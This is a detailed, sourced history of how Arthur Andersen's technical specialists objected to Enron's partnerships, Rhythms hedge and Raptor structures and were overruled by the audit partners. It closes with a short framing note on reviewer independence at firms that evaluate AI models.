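# Arthur Andersen's technical reviewers and the Enron audit: how the objections were overruled, and what this means for AI evaluation firms

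## How an audit was reviewed inside Arthur Andersen, and what Enron was worth to the firm

Arthur Andersen LLP was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, and by the end of the 1990s its largest client was Enron Corp., a gas and electricity company in Houston. Andersen audited Enron from the merger that created the company in 1985 until Enron dismissed the firm in January 2002. Enron had filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that its accounts had been wrong since 1997. Before any of this came out, accounting specialists in Andersen's central office had objected to several of Enron's transactions, but the partners who served Enron went ahead regardless. They were able to do so partly because of how the firm divided authority and partly because of money. The same question of whether a reviewer can hold out against the organisation under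 review now arises for the outside bodies that test AI developers' models.

### What an audit opinion is, and why the client pays for it

A company writes its own accounts. The auditor examines them and signs an audit opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Andersen (2002) relied on this division of labour when it defended itself over Enron, arguing that the auditor only expresses an opinion on statements the company has prepared.

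Andersen gave Enron an unqualified opinion, one without reservations, for each year from 1997 to 2000. In each, Andersen stated that Enron's accounts presented the company's position fairly, in all material respects (with no errors large enough to matter to an investor), under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US rules a company's accounts must follow. Andersen also stated that it had followed the profession's auditing standards in its own checking. The wording appears in the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, in which the state's licensing agency brought disciplinary charges against seven Andersen accountants.

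The word "fairly" matters because compliance with GAAP does not settle whether an audit opinion is justified. In 1969 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Simon* that such compliance is persuasive evidence, but the critical test is whether the accounts as a whole give a fair picture. So auditors have grounds to object if they think a company has met the letter of a rule while hiding what it is really doing. They can qualify the opinion, withhold it or resign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds*, Andersen told its people to walk off a job if they met unreasonable resistance.

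Investors and lenders rely on the audit opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Credit rating agencies rely on it too, and Enron needed an investment-grade rating to run its energy trading business. Directors also rely on it, perhaps more than they should. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 past and present Enron directors for *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), and they said they had reasonably relied on assurances from management, Andersen and the company's outside law firm. One of them, Lord Wakeham, a chartered accountant, took Enron's practices to be within GAAP because Andersen had approved them. In their report on the collapse for Enron's board, reprinted in Baird and Picker's course reader *Enron* (2002), William Powers and Raymond Troubh thought the directors had been entitled to rely on Andersen to a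 point. The Senate investigators were much less forgiving. In the bankruptcy case, *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003) concluded that Enron could not have used its transactions to distort its results without Andersen's certification and approvals.

US law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. Anyone can then read the auditor's opinion for free, so the auditor cannot charge readers, and the company pays instead. The auditor formally works for the shareholders, through the board and its audit committee (the directors who oversee the auditor), but in practice it deals with management. The chairman of Enron's audit committee held the post for more than ten years and rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings. None of the other members whom Senate investigators interviewed had ever telephoned the firm. When a senator asked the chairman whether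 he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no, adding, "They would not last very long if they did that." Abernathy, an expert interviewed by Knowledge@Emory (2002), called payment by the client the real conflict of interest and said he did not know how to fix it.

### Who reviewed the Enron audit

From 1997 until December 2001, David Duncan was the engagement partner for Enron, meaning the partner in charge of its audit. He and his engagement team of partners and staff decided which of Enron's accounting treatments to accept, what changes to ask for and what to tell the audit committee.

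An argument over "prepays" shows most clearly how far that authority went in practice. *In the Matter of Michael Lowther, CPA* (2008), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of the securities markets, describes it. In a prepay, a bank paid Enron a large sum up front, supposedly for a commodity that Enron would deliver later, and Enron promised a larger sum to an entity the bank sponsored. The commodity went round in a circle, so nobody bore any price risk and the deal was in effect a loan. Enron took in over $5 billion this way between 1997 and September 2001 without reporting it as debt. During the audits for 1999 and 2000, Duncan's team told Enron that it ought to disclose more, and Duncan gave senior management wording that another Andersen client used. Management refused. Duncan then discussed it with Lowther and others, and they decided that the accounts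 complied with GAAP anyway. The SEC found that the accounts did not comply.

Michael Lowther was the concurring partner, a second partner who had to agree before Andersen could issue the opinion. His job was to provide further assurance that the accounts followed GAAP and that the audit had followed auditing standards. This gave him a veto, and the SEC described him as authorising the opinions. He also ran Andersen's energy audit division in Houston, which made him an odd choice to check the audit of a Houston energy company. The SEC concluded in 2008 that he had repeatedly acted unreasonably in going along with the audit team. Lowther settled the charge of improper professional conduct, which has a lower bar than fraud, without admitting or denying the findings.

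The practice director, a regional partner whom teams consulted on difficult or risky audits, ranked above both of them but was outside the audit itself. In the spring of 2000, before Enron signed anything, Duncan's team took the Raptors, four entities that Enron used to report hedges against falls in the value of its investments, to Lowther and the practice director. The team kept consulting both men through 2001. The SEC described the practice director as being consulted, whereas Lowther had to give his agreement. Regional partners' titles overlapped somewhat. Michael Odom, who later testified to Congress, was head of risk management in the Houston office, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen executives linked to Enron case*.

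The Professional Standards Group (PSG) was the firm's central group of accounting specialists, and engagement teams took hard questions to it. Dorsey Baskin was its managing director when he testified in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002).

John Stewart was Andersen's director of US accounting standards. He also sat on the Emerging Issues Task Force, the panel through which the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes GAAP, settles questions that the existing rules leave open. The task force had issued the guidance on which Enron's off-the-books entities depended. Stewart worked from specific rules, which makes his later objections to Enron harder to dismiss as personal preference. When a colleague suggested in August 1999 that a proposed treatment might violate the standard setters'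 general concepts, Stewart replied, in an email that Batson quoted, that those concepts had "little to do with how we in practice respond to day to day questions".

Benjamin Neuhausen was a partner in Chicago. Carl Bass, also a partner, had worked on the 1997 audit of JEDI, an investment partnership that Enron ran with the California public employees' pension fund. The Texas board later charged him and six other accountants over that work. In March 2001 Andersen took Bass off Enron matters at Enron's request.

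### Could the specialists say no?

In practice, the Professional Standards Group (PSG) had little or no power to make an audit team follow its advice. Neuhausen gave evidence when Andersen stood trial for obstruction of justice in 2002. Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* reported his account of a dispute over the Raptors, in which Duncan argued his case before the PSG, Stewart and Bass concluded against him, and his team ignored the advice. The article described the group as one that advises auditors on complicated matters, and its role does seem to have been only advisory. The SEC's account of who allowed the audit opinions to be issued cites Lowther's authorisation and does not mention any need for the PSG's consent.

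That is evidence of what partners did, not of a written policy. A contributor to the Journal of Accountancy went further and blamed the policy itself, writing that Andersen let its local offices override accounting decisions made in Chicago and that no other national firm allowed this. The first claim fits Neuhausen's testimony. The second may well be true, but it is hearsay, because the writer relied on press reports, and confirming it would take the rival firms' own manuals.

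Andersen's structure favoured the local offices, whatever the written rule said. *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds* describes tight central controls at the firm and links them with Leonard Spacek and the 1950s and 1960s. By 2001, according to *Honest Beginnings*, a chapter on the firm's history, Andersen was a network of about 350 freestanding offices in 84 countries, and its staff understood that the acts of one office did not reflect on the whole. An objection from a specialist in Chicago therefore counted only if somebody with authority over the Enron audit adopted it. Duncan could adopt it or Lowther could refuse to concur, but the PSG's own signature was not required.

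### Special purpose entities and the three percent test

Most of the arguments between the specialists and the Enron team were about special purpose entities (SPEs). An SPE is a separate legal entity that a company, called the sponsor, sets up for a narrow purpose, often to hold assets or debt. The accounting question is whether the sponsor must consolidate the SPE, which means including its assets, debts and losses in the sponsor's own accounts. Under GAAP, the presumption is that a company consolidates whatever it controls.

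There was an exception for SPEs. As the Texas board summarised the rules of the time, a sponsor could leave an SPE out of its consolidated accounts if it did not control the entity and if an independent owner had made a substantive investment that stayed at risk for the whole life of the deal. The SEC's staff took the view that this outside investment had to be at least 3% of the entity's total capital, a requirement known as the three percent test. The staff held that 3% was a minimum and that the right level depended on the facts of each case, but structures such as Enron's were designed to meet only the minimum.

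Suppose a company owns a power plant worth $100 million. It sets up an SPE, which borrows $97 million from a bank, raises $3 million from an outside investor, and buys the plant for $100 million. If the SPE passes the test, the company reports $100 million of cash coming in and no new debt. If it fails, the company must consolidate it, which puts the plant and the $97 million loan on the company's books and removes the sale. Now suppose the company quietly promises to repay $1 million of the investor's money whatever happens. Only $2 million is still at risk, which is below the minimum, so the SPE fails and the whole $97 million loan goes on the company's books. Each dollar of outside money that was really at risk could therefore keep about $32 of borrowing off the books (97 divided by 3). This gave the company a strong reason to raise exactly the minimum from outside, and gave an auditor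 good reason to ask where that money came from.

Chewco, an SPE that Enron created in 1997 to buy the pension fund's share of JEDI, failed in this way. JEDI's price was $383 million and Chewco's outside capital was $11.49 million, exactly 3%. The Texas board alleged that Barclays Bank had advanced nearly all of that capital to Chewco's owners and had required about $6.6 million in reserves as security, which JEDI funded. Without the reserves, less than $5 million was at risk, or about 1.3% of the price. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it should have consolidated both entities. Doing so raised its reported debt for 1997 by $711 million.

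A transaction could also have the required 3% of outside equity and still be a sham. Enron was about $500 million short of the cash flow it had led the rating agencies to expect for 1999. In December Citigroup put $485 million of debt and $15 million (3%) of outside equity into an SPE called Nahanni. Nahanni bought $500 million of Treasury bills and contributed them to a partnership that Enron consolidated. Two days before the year ended, the partnership sold the bills, and Enron counted the proceeds as cash from its ordinary operations. Enron borrowed the money from the partnership to pay down debt, then returned all of it in mid-January. The SEC calculated that this one-month loan made up 41% of the cash flow Enron reported for the year. Lowther reviewed the paperwork as concurring partner, but the SEC found that he missed the red flags, and the deal went through.

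Batson traced virtually all of Enron's $979 million of net income for 2000, and about $8.6 billion of debt missing from its balance sheet, to six accounting techniques. Andersen had helped with and approved all six.

### What Enron paid

Senate investigators reported that Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week. About $25 million of that was for the audit and $27 million for other work. Batson's figure for 2000 is lower, at $47.9 million, after $26.5 million in 1998 and $46.4 million in 1999. The difference may be due to timing or to what each count included. Both figures for 2000 are nearly double Batson's figure for 1998. In October 1999 an Andersen partner congratulating the team called Enron the firm's largest client "by a wide margin".

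Most of the $27 million in "other" fees came from checking Enron's accounts and internal controls and from accounting advice on how to design its SPEs, according to Batson. People often assume that the money corrupted Andersen by paying for consultants who had nothing to do with the audit. The Senate investigators noted $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and on LJM, the partnerships that Enron's chief financial officer managed, and about $1.3 million more for the Raptors. Abernathy, the expert in the Emory interview, thought audit partners cared only about their own group's revenue and were indifferent to consulting. If he was right, splitting off the consultants would have done little to change the incentives of Enron's auditors, since much of the "other" money came from work closely tied to the audit. The advisory work also left Andersen judging structures that it had been paid to help design.

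Enron's $52 million was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which was around $9 billion a year from 85,000 employees. Spread over 350 offices, that revenue comes to roughly $26 million per office, so Enron alone paid as much as two average offices took in. Houston was certainly bigger than average, but Andersen was a private partnership and published no revenue for single offices. Enron's share of Houston's revenue can therefore only be estimated, and researchers on client size have since attempted estimates of this kind. Enron was the firm's largest client, so nothing else in Duncan's portfolio can have come close to it.

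Enron therefore mattered little to the partnership as a whole, at 0.6% of revenue, but most of the career of the man who decided what to accept from it depended on the account, and it mattered a great deal to the Houston partners he consulted. The specialists in Chicago, for whom Enron mattered least, had no vote. The audit team was also often negotiating with former colleagues, because at least 86 Andersen accountants left for jobs at Enron between 1989 and 2000, some of them for senior posts in its accounting and treasury departments.

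### "Maximum risk"

Every year, Andersen's engagement team put Enron in the "maximum risk" category in a document known as a SMART, which the firm used to help decide whether to keep a client. The team wrote that Enron's related-party deals, and deals whose form differed from their substance, created an "extreme" or "very significant" risk to Enron's financial reporting. In separate questionnaires on the risk of fraud, it noted undue emphasis on earnings targets, "highly aggressive accounting" and a heavy dependence on debt. Duncan and four other partners signed the analysis for 2000. Lowther read the SMARTs and attended the annual meetings on whether to keep Enron.

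Andersen passed a version of this on to the client. On 7 February 1999, Duncan and three colleagues gave Enron's audit committee a one-page sheet listing four areas of accounting, each with at least one rating of "H" for high risk. Duncan's own notes for the meeting covered nine practices, all rated high on at least one count. At the bottom he wrote that Andersen was "on board with all of these", though many pushed limits and others could take a different view. A lawyer for Thomas Bauer, another partner on the team, confirmed that the discussion followed those notes. The committee's chairman did not recall hearing that Enron's practices pushed limits. Andersen recommended no change, and no director asked for one. Batson found that Andersen also calculated how much of Enron's income in 1999 and 2000 came from several of these methods, but did not give the audit committee the figures.

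Under the auditing standards, a high risk of fraud should lead an auditor to be more sceptical, gather stronger evidence and rely less on what management says. The Texas board alleged that on Chewco the auditors had the risk assessment but did not add the procedures it called for. The SEC made a similar finding about Lowther and the Raptors. The rating also did not change who made the decisions at Andersen. The engagement partner and concurring partner still decided on a maximum-risk client's accounting, and the PSG's role was still advisory. The rating did feed into the yearly decision on whether to keep Enron as a client, and the firm kept it every time, most controversially in February 2001.

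## 1999: the specialists' first objections to Enron's partnerships

In the spring of 1999 Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, proposed setting up and running a private investment partnership that would do business with Enron. He would have a duty to get Enron a good price and a personal stake in the partnership on the other side of the deal. On 28 May Benjamin Neuhausen of the PSG emailed his opinion of the plan to David Duncan, Andersen's engagement partner for Enron.

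### Neuhausen's email and Duncan's condition

Neuhausen wrote that, accounting aside, a venture managed by the CFO was a "terrible" business idea, with "Conflicts of interest galore", and he could not see why any director in his or her right mind would approve it. He also saw several accounting obstacles. Even if Enron got past all of them, the partnership would still be a related party, meaning one close enough to the company to influence the terms of a deal. The accounting standard FAS 57 would therefore require Enron to disclose its dealings with the partnership, and Neuhausen asked whether Enron would want to do that every year.

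Enron only partly disclosed the partnerships. The notes to its 1999 accounts mentioned a partnership run by a senior Enron officer but did not name Fastow. William Powers and his colleagues, reporting to Enron's board, found the related-party notes obtuse.

In the passages that investigators quoted, Neuhausen wrote mostly about business sense, and Andersen could not refuse to sign Enron's accounts because a deal was unwise. But the conflict of interest also mattered to the accounting. An auditor can treat a price agreed by two independent parties as evidence of what an asset is worth. If one man is involved on both sides, the price is much weaker evidence, and any profit that Enron booked on the sale is open to doubt.

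Duncan replied on 1 June that he "really couldn't agree more" on the business point. He told Neuhausen that he had already acted on it, that Andersen would accept the venture only if Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board discussed and approved it, and that Fastow had agreed to this.

The condition that Enron's directors approve the venture had some value. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a company that did business with Enron, but the chief executive could waive the ban without asking the board if he found that the arrangement would not harm Enron. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations thought that the idea of asking the directors may have come from Andersen, which would mean that Duncan had added a safeguard. But he had agreed on the condition with Fastow, the person with the conflict of interest, and it settled only who had to approve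 the venture, not whether the terms were fair.

Formally, Enron met most of the condition. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, approved the waiver and asked the board to ratify it, which it did on 28 June 1999. Enron's outside law firm reviewed the matter in 2001 and found, in a letter that Baird and Picker reprint, that Fastow's plan appeared to have been "fully discussed" with the Office of the Chairman before the board approved it. It is less clear whether the general counsel gave his own approval.

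The board discussed the proposal only briefly. The directors received the papers by fax three days before a special meeting held by telephone, and the proposal skipped the Finance Committee, which normally saw such proposals first. During the one-hour meeting, the directors also dealt with a major stock split, more shares for the staff compensation plan, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East, and heard Lay talk about a reorganisation. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, later explained the hurry by saying that the quarter was about to end and Enron did not want to report with an unhedged investment on its books.

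Some directors told Senate investigators that they had been reassured by an outside accounting firm's opinion that the terms were fair. But PricewaterhouseCoopers' opinion is dated 17 August, seven weeks after the deal closed, and the board's June papers did not mention it.

The directors did not hear what Neuhausen thought either. Batson accepted that accountants do not answer for their clients' business decisions, but he found no evidence that Andersen ever told Enron how serious the concerns within Andersen were. None of the directors interviewed by the Senate investigators could recall Andersen objecting to any transaction. Duncan was therefore relying on the board to stop a bad idea, while the board was relying on Andersen to tell it if something was wrong. An email to the audit committee might have fixed this, or it might have changed nothing, since the directors voted for the partnership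 even after being told plainly that the CFO would manage it.

### LJM1 and the Rhythms shares

Fastow named the partnership LJM1, apparently after the initials of his wife and children. Its first deal concerned Enron's stake in Rhythms NetConnections, a high-speed internet company. The fullest account is in the report by Powers and his colleagues, which is also printed in the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Enron Collapse* (2002).

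Enron had bought 5.4 million Rhythms shares in March 1998 for $10 million, or $1.85 each. Rhythms went public in April 1999 at $21 a share and closed its first day at $69. By May Enron's stake was worth about $300 million. (The Senate investigators wrote that Enron had bought at the public offering, but at $21 a share $10 million would have paid for fewer than half a million shares.)

Enron carried the stake at market value, so it had already counted the rise as profit and would have to count any fall as a loss. If the shares dropped from $56 to $30, for example, Enron would have to report a loss of about $140 million. It could not sell the shares, because it had agreed to hold them until the end of the year. The usual protection would be a hedge, a second contract that gains value when the first investment loses it, such as a put option, which is the right to sell at a fixed price. But the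 stake was so large and the shares so volatile that a bank would have charged a great deal for a put option, if it had been willing to sell one at all.

Enron had something else to pay with. It held contracts to buy its own shares at fixed prices, and because its share price had risen, those contracts had become valuable. Accounting rules do not let a company report a profit on its own shares, so the gain was useless for Enron's earnings. One section of the presentation to the board on 28 June was headed "Current ENE Stock Positions of Little Value to Enron" (ENE was the company's stock symbol). The plan was to turn that value into a hedge, because Enron could count gains on a hedge as profit. It worked like this:

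1. Fastow put $1 million into LJM1, and two outside investors linked to banks put in $7.5 million each.
2. On 30 June Enron transferred 3.4 million of its own shares to LJM1. They were worth about $276 million on the market, but they came with a four-year ban on selling, so the two sides valued them 39% lower, at about $168 million.
3. In return LJM1 gave Enron a promise to pay $64 million and a put option that they valued at $104 million. The option allowed Enron to sell all its Rhythms shares for $56 each in June 2004.
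4. LJM1 passed the duty to honour the option to a subsidiary known as Swap Sub, and gave it 1.6 million of the Enron shares and $3.75 million in cash.

Enron paid for the hedge with shares that it could otherwise have sold or kept, although the board heard that it would come "at no cost to Enron". The protection was also weak because almost everything Swap Sub owned was Enron stock. If Rhythms had become worthless, Swap Sub would have owed Enron about $302 million. Its 1.6 million Enron shares would have covered that only if their price had more than doubled, from about $81 to more than $185. If both companies' shares fell together, as they might in a general market slide, Enron would be left with a claim on an entity that could pay only in Enron shares.

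Vincent Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, told Powers's investigators that he had advised against the deal before Enron went ahead with it. His reasons were Fastow's conflict of interest, a payoff tilted in LJM1's favour, and the risk that an entity funded with Enron stock would be unable to pay.

### Why the hedge failed the three percent test

The hedge could help Enron's earnings only if Swap Sub stayed out of Enron's consolidated accounts. If Enron had to consolidate it, the option would be a contract between two parts of the same company, and any gain on one side would cancel a loss on the other. To stay out, Swap Sub had to pass the three percent test for outside capital.

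Swap Sub had no such capital when it started. Its Enron shares were worth about $80 million at the discounted value, and the cash brought its assets to about $84 million. The option it had written to Enron was a liability of $104 million. Its equity, what the owners would have left after it paid what it owed, was therefore about minus $20 million.

Whether Swap Sub had enough equity depended on how the shares were valued. Without the 39% discount, they would have been worth about $130 million and Swap Sub would have seemed to have equity of about $30 million. But Enron and LJM1 had used the discount when they priced the deal, so it is hard to see why the auditors should have dropped it when they tested the entity. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that the valuations had been complex, and that when the firm reviewed the deal again that October, it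 decided its team had been wrong to pass it.

Enron then corrected its accounts. Consolidating Swap Sub cut its reported 1999 profit of $893 million by $95 million and its 2000 profit by $8 million. Nearly 11% of the profit Enron had reported for 1999 came from this one hedge.

Neuhausen's email, written a month before the deal closed, did not predict this error. The quoted parts are about the conflict of interest and disclosure. Andersen's team passed Swap Sub because it misjudged whether the entity had enough capital, and the emails quoted from that spring show no specialist objecting on that ground. The Rhythms hedge is therefore a better example of a correct warning about the business than of a PSG warning overruled on the accounting.

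When Enron unwound the hedge in the spring of 2000, the terms were generous to LJM1's side. By then Fastow and five other Enron employees had formed a partnership called Southampton, which had taken over an interest in Swap Sub. The Powers Report found that the Fastow family's foundation put in $25,000 and received $4.5 million about two months later. Two of the employees each put in about $5,800 and received roughly $1 million.

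### LJM2 and the question of control

Directors later described LJM1 as a vehicle for a single transaction, although the June papers had shown otherwise. LJM1 went on to buy part of a Brazilian power plant from Enron and debt certificates issued by another of Enron's off-the-books entities. In October 1999 Fastow returned to the board with LJM2, a larger partnership meant to buy Enron's assets regularly. The Finance Committee approved it at a 90-minute meeting on 11 October, and the full board did so the next day. On 13 October Merrill Lynch issued the document offering investors stakes in LJM2. Fastow had approved the document before the directors voted, so he evidently did not expect them to refuse. One director, Robert Belfer, received a copy in the post and threw it away without reading it.

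Andersen's main accounting worry was that it could hardly treat the partnership as outside Enron's control if Enron's own CFO, Fastow, ran it. Fastow answered that the outside investors could remove him whenever they liked. In a memorandum on LJM2 dated 31 December 1999, Andersen's team found that the investors could remove him only by winning two separate votes, each by a supermajority (more than a simple majority). The team described this as "at the very upper limit of what may be acceptable", and Andersen accepted it.

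The accounting objection mattered more to Enron than Neuhausen's opinion of the plan, because if Enron controlled Fastow's partnership, it could not use the partnership to move assets and debts off its books. On the question of control, the engagement team chose the answer most favourable to Enron that it thought it could defend.

### Carl Bass loses an audit and joins the PSG

Carl Bass audited an Enron subsidiary until 1999. According to Fox News, he testified at Andersen's trial in 2002 that he was removed from the job because the company thought he was "too rule-oriented". The Fox News report does not name the subsidiary or the person who made the decision. If his account is right, he had already lost one assignment because Enron complained about his strictness, two years before Andersen took him off Enron matters altogether in March 2001.

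Bass moved to the PSG, probably that same year. Fox News gives no date for the move, but by 18 December 1999 he was advising John Stewart in Chicago about the Enron team's accounting. Andersen evidently did not consider strictness a fault in a specialist. In the PSG, Bass saw more of Enron's most difficult transactions but had less power over them. A partner who audits a subsidiary has a say in whether its figures are acceptable, whereas Duncan was free to ignore a PSG member's advice.

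### "Derivatives cannot hedge derivatives"

Bass's email of 18 December dealt only with accounting. He told Stewart that he had raised an objection with Duncan about Enron's use of one derivative to hedge another. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as gas or a company's shares. "Derivatives cannot hedge derivatives for accounting purposes", Bass wrote, as quoted by CNN/Money (2002). He added that this was true both under the existing rules and under FASB 133, a new standard that had not yet taken effect. He asked whether Duncan thought his accounting worked even under the new standard, and answered, "No way."

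The objection concerns hedge accounting. Normally, a company reports a loss on a derivative straight away. If the derivative protects something that the company does not carry at market value, such as a sale it expects to make next year, hedge accounting allows it to hold the loss back and report it in the same year as the gain on the sale, so that the two offset each other.

Hedge accounting is unnecessary when the item being protected is itself a derivative carried at market value, because its gains and losses already go into profit as they happen. Allowing it there would let a company postpone reporting losses. For example, a company holding a contract that has lost $20 million could call it a hedge of a second derivative and leave the loss out of this year's profit. On Bass's reading, the company has to report the loss now. So if Enron was deferring a loss in this way, his objection meant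 that it should take the charge immediately.

The published extracts do not include the size of any such charge or the name of the transaction. The transaction was probably not the Rhythms hedge, because Enron carried its Rhythms shares at market value and did not need hedge accounting for the put option to offset them. The shares were also not derivatives. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* says more broadly that Bass's emails expressed discomfort that Enron was recognising income on some transactions and using its own stock to back certain derivative contracts.

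In another email that December, which Fox News quoted, Bass doubted whether "he", most likely Duncan, understood "how much we cannot support this". If Bass did mean Duncan, he had this doubt even though he had already raised his objection with Duncan directly.

Bass kept raising concerns in early 2000. On 1 February he wrote to Stewart about a "complicated series of Enron derivatives". Three days later he wrote that he was "still bothered" by an SPE partnership he considered non-substantive, which in this setting usually means that the outside investor had too little at stake for the entity to count as independent. The Los Angeles Times reported that his warnings went unheeded. There is no sign that the team changed its accounting in response to any of them, and Andersen gave the 1999 accounts an unqualified opinion.

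On 7 February 2000, three days after Bass's second February email, Duncan presented the 1999 audit to Enron's audit committee. Batson found that Duncan may have repeated his warning of the year before, that others could take a different view of the accounting. But in its slide for the meeting, Andersen blamed the number of difficult judgements on the "sophistication" of Enron's business practices, while in Batson's view the risk came from aggressive accounting that Andersen supported. Duncan's handwritten notes for the meeting include an assurance to the committee that Andersen was "on board with the company's positions or you would hear about them".

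## 2000: the Raptors, the Blockbuster venture and the memos that misreported the specialists

By the spring of 2000 Enron was unwinding the Rhythms hedge and preparing to reuse the idea on a much larger scale. Much of its quarterly earnings now came from unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of investments a company still owns. Many of these investments were volatile, so during 2000 Enron set up the four Raptors with LJM2, Andrew Fastow's second partnership, to hedge against falls in their value.

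Enron's managers proposed which investments to protect. On 10 May 2000 David Delainey sent a list of "raptor" candidates from Enron North America, a subsidiary, to Ben Glisan, a senior Enron officer who worked on the structures. He copied in Fastow and Jeff Skilling, Enron's president. That afternoon a colleague, Colwell, forwarded the list to Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer (Colwell 2000).

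Approval could be quick. An employee completed Enron's *LJM2 Approval Sheet* (2000) for Raptor II on 26 June, for a closing on 30 June, the last day of the quarter. The form had boxes for sales and purchases. Raptor II was neither, so the employee entered it under "other" as the "creation of hedging structure".

### One Raptor in numbers

LJM2 put $30 million into each of Raptors I, II and IV. Enron put its own shares into each one and took back a note, which was the Raptor's promise to pay Enron later. Raptor III instead held warrants, or rights to buy shares, in a company that Enron was spinning off. The notes from all four Raptors came to $1.2 billion.

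In draft design slides that the Department of Justice published as a trial exhibit, $500 million of Enron shares and a $50 million note are exchanged for a $375 million note, a $25 million partnership interest and an agreement restricting the sale of the shares, valued at $150 million. The restriction therefore reduced the price of the shares by 30%, compared with 39% in the Rhythms deal. Enron did not need cash to buy its hedges. If the Raptor sold Enron a hedge for $25 million, the $375 million note fell to $350 million.

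At this stage a Raptor of that size easily passed the three percent test, because three percent of $550 million is $16.5 million and LJM2 had put in nearly twice as much.

Then, before the Raptor had hedged anything, Enron paid it $41 million for a put option on Enron's own shares. The option looked like insurance against a fall in the share price. The $41 million went to LJM2, which recovered its $30 million plus a profit. According to the SEC, Fastow and others had arranged this in undisclosed side agreements. LJM2 also recovered its money from Raptor III, through a distribution instead of an option.

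The SEC called this a short-term return on investment "in excess of 130%". LJM2 put in $30 million and received $41 million, a profit of $11 million, or 37%. The SEC seems to have counted the returned capital as part of the return, since $41 million is 137% of $30 million. The SEC's figure could also be an annual rate, because a 37% profit over three months is about 147% a year before compounding. That is less likely, because the SEC applied one figure to every Raptor and called it short-term.

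Once LJM2 had the $41 million, the Raptor failed the three percent test. According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's summary of the rule in its Chewco case, the sponsor should consolidate the entity if an investor withdraws its capital early, and the investor has to put in more money if a payment takes its stake below the minimum. LJM2 had nothing left at risk and had added no more money. Enron should therefore have consolidated the Raptors, and the hedges would then not have improved its earnings, as with Swap Sub in 1999.

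The $41 million is hard to defend as income from selling an option, which the Raptor could pay out while leaving LJM2's original $30 million of capital in place. The seller of an option earns its fee by carrying a risk, but Enron settled this option early and gave up the protection it had just bought. The SEC called these payments "economically irrational". The option had never been worth much as insurance, because the Raptor owned mostly Enron shares and would have been least able to pay Enron when the share price fell.

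### Why the hedges moved no risk

With LJM2's money gone, only Enron's own stock backed the hedges. Suppose a Raptor holds $500 million of Enron shares and owes Enron $375 million on its note, as in the draft slides, leaving out the smaller items. Enron uses it to hedge a technology investment, and the investment loses $100 million. The amount the Raptor can pay then depends on Enron's share price.

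| Value of the Raptor's Enron shares | Left after the $375 million note | Paid on the hedge | Loss that still falls on Enron's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $125 million | $100 million | none |
| $450 million (down 10%) | $75 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| $375 million (down 25%) | nothing | nothing | $100 million |

Paying the hedge before the note would not help, because Enron is owed both and would lose on the note instead.

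Even if the share price holds, nobody outside Enron bears the loss, because LJM2 has already been paid and the Raptor pays Enron out of shares that came from Enron. The company ends up roughly where it would have been if it had sold $100 million of its own stock to make up for a bad investment. Enron could legally have done that, but it could not have called the proceeds profit. The Raptors let it report almost the same result as a gain on a hedge. Batson described them as hedges "for financial statement purposes only".

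People close to the deals knew how much depended on Enron's stock price. An undated email that the Department of Justice published as another exhibit mentions a table that Enron was preparing as it planned to merge the four Raptors. The table would show the merged entity's "credit capacity", or ability to pay, at different Enron share prices.

Leaving LJM2's $30 million in each Raptor would have made little economic difference. The Raptors might have passed the outside-equity test, but outsiders would have absorbed at most $120 million of losses across all four entities, against $1.2 billion of notes. An auditor who checked only the percentage of outside equity could approve a hedge that left Enron with most of the risk.

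### Bass's objections

In early February 2000, Carl Bass sent two emails about a complicated series of Enron derivatives and a partnership he thought was non-substantive. CNN/Money did not name the transaction, but it may well have been the first Raptor. Batson dated the Raptor transactions from January 2000, when Enron was presumably still designing the first one. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bass was uncomfortable with Enron using its own stock to back derivatives, as three of the Raptors did. The main alternative is the Rhythms hedge, which also depended on Enron stock. If the emails were about the Raptors, Andersen had Bass's objection before Enron signed anything, when the engagement team could still have asked for a different design.

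Calling an entity "non-substantive" was a strong objection because the term could apply even when the paperwork showed enough outside capital. Bass later told Batson's investigators under oath that he had been unaware of Fastow's side agreements in Enron's SPE deals, so his doubts must have come from information Andersen already had.

Bass was more explicit about the Raptors in an email that Fox News quoted. He admitted to "a jaded view of these transactions" and wrote that, as he understood it, a Raptor was keeping Enron from having to report a $100 million loss on an internet investment.

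Bass's account needs some caution because he probably wrote that email in 2001, while answering complaints about his attitude, and had a strong incentive to stress that he had been right. But his account is supported by Neuhausen's testimony that Stewart and Bass had rejected Duncan's position on the Raptors. Bass said that he had not complained to Enron about the Raptors, so the argument should have stayed inside Andersen.

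### What Duncan, Lowther and Odom accepted

Michael Lowther, the concurring partner, and the practice director both saw the Raptor design before Enron signed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Michael Odom, CPA* (2008) identifies Odom, the Houston risk manager who later testified to Congress, as the practice director for the Gulf Coast region and describes his job. Andersen's audit manual gave practice directors authority to oversee how teams resolved issues with clients, and it normally required teams to consult on significant or unusual matters and difficult judgements. A practice director's level of involvement depended on the team's own risk rating. Enron had the highest possible rating, and Odom had read the yearly risk assessments.

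The SEC concluded that Odom, like Lowther, had concurred with the team's faulty conclusions and authorised Andersen to issue its audit opinions. At least three partners (Odom, Lowther and Duncan) could therefore have stopped the Raptors from reaching the audited accounts in the form Enron wanted, and none of them worked in the PSG.

All three approved the Raptors even though there were several warning signs in the terms of the put options:

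- The $41 million price matched exactly the return that LJM2 was aiming for.
- LJM2 received the money soon after signing, before the Raptor had hedged anything.
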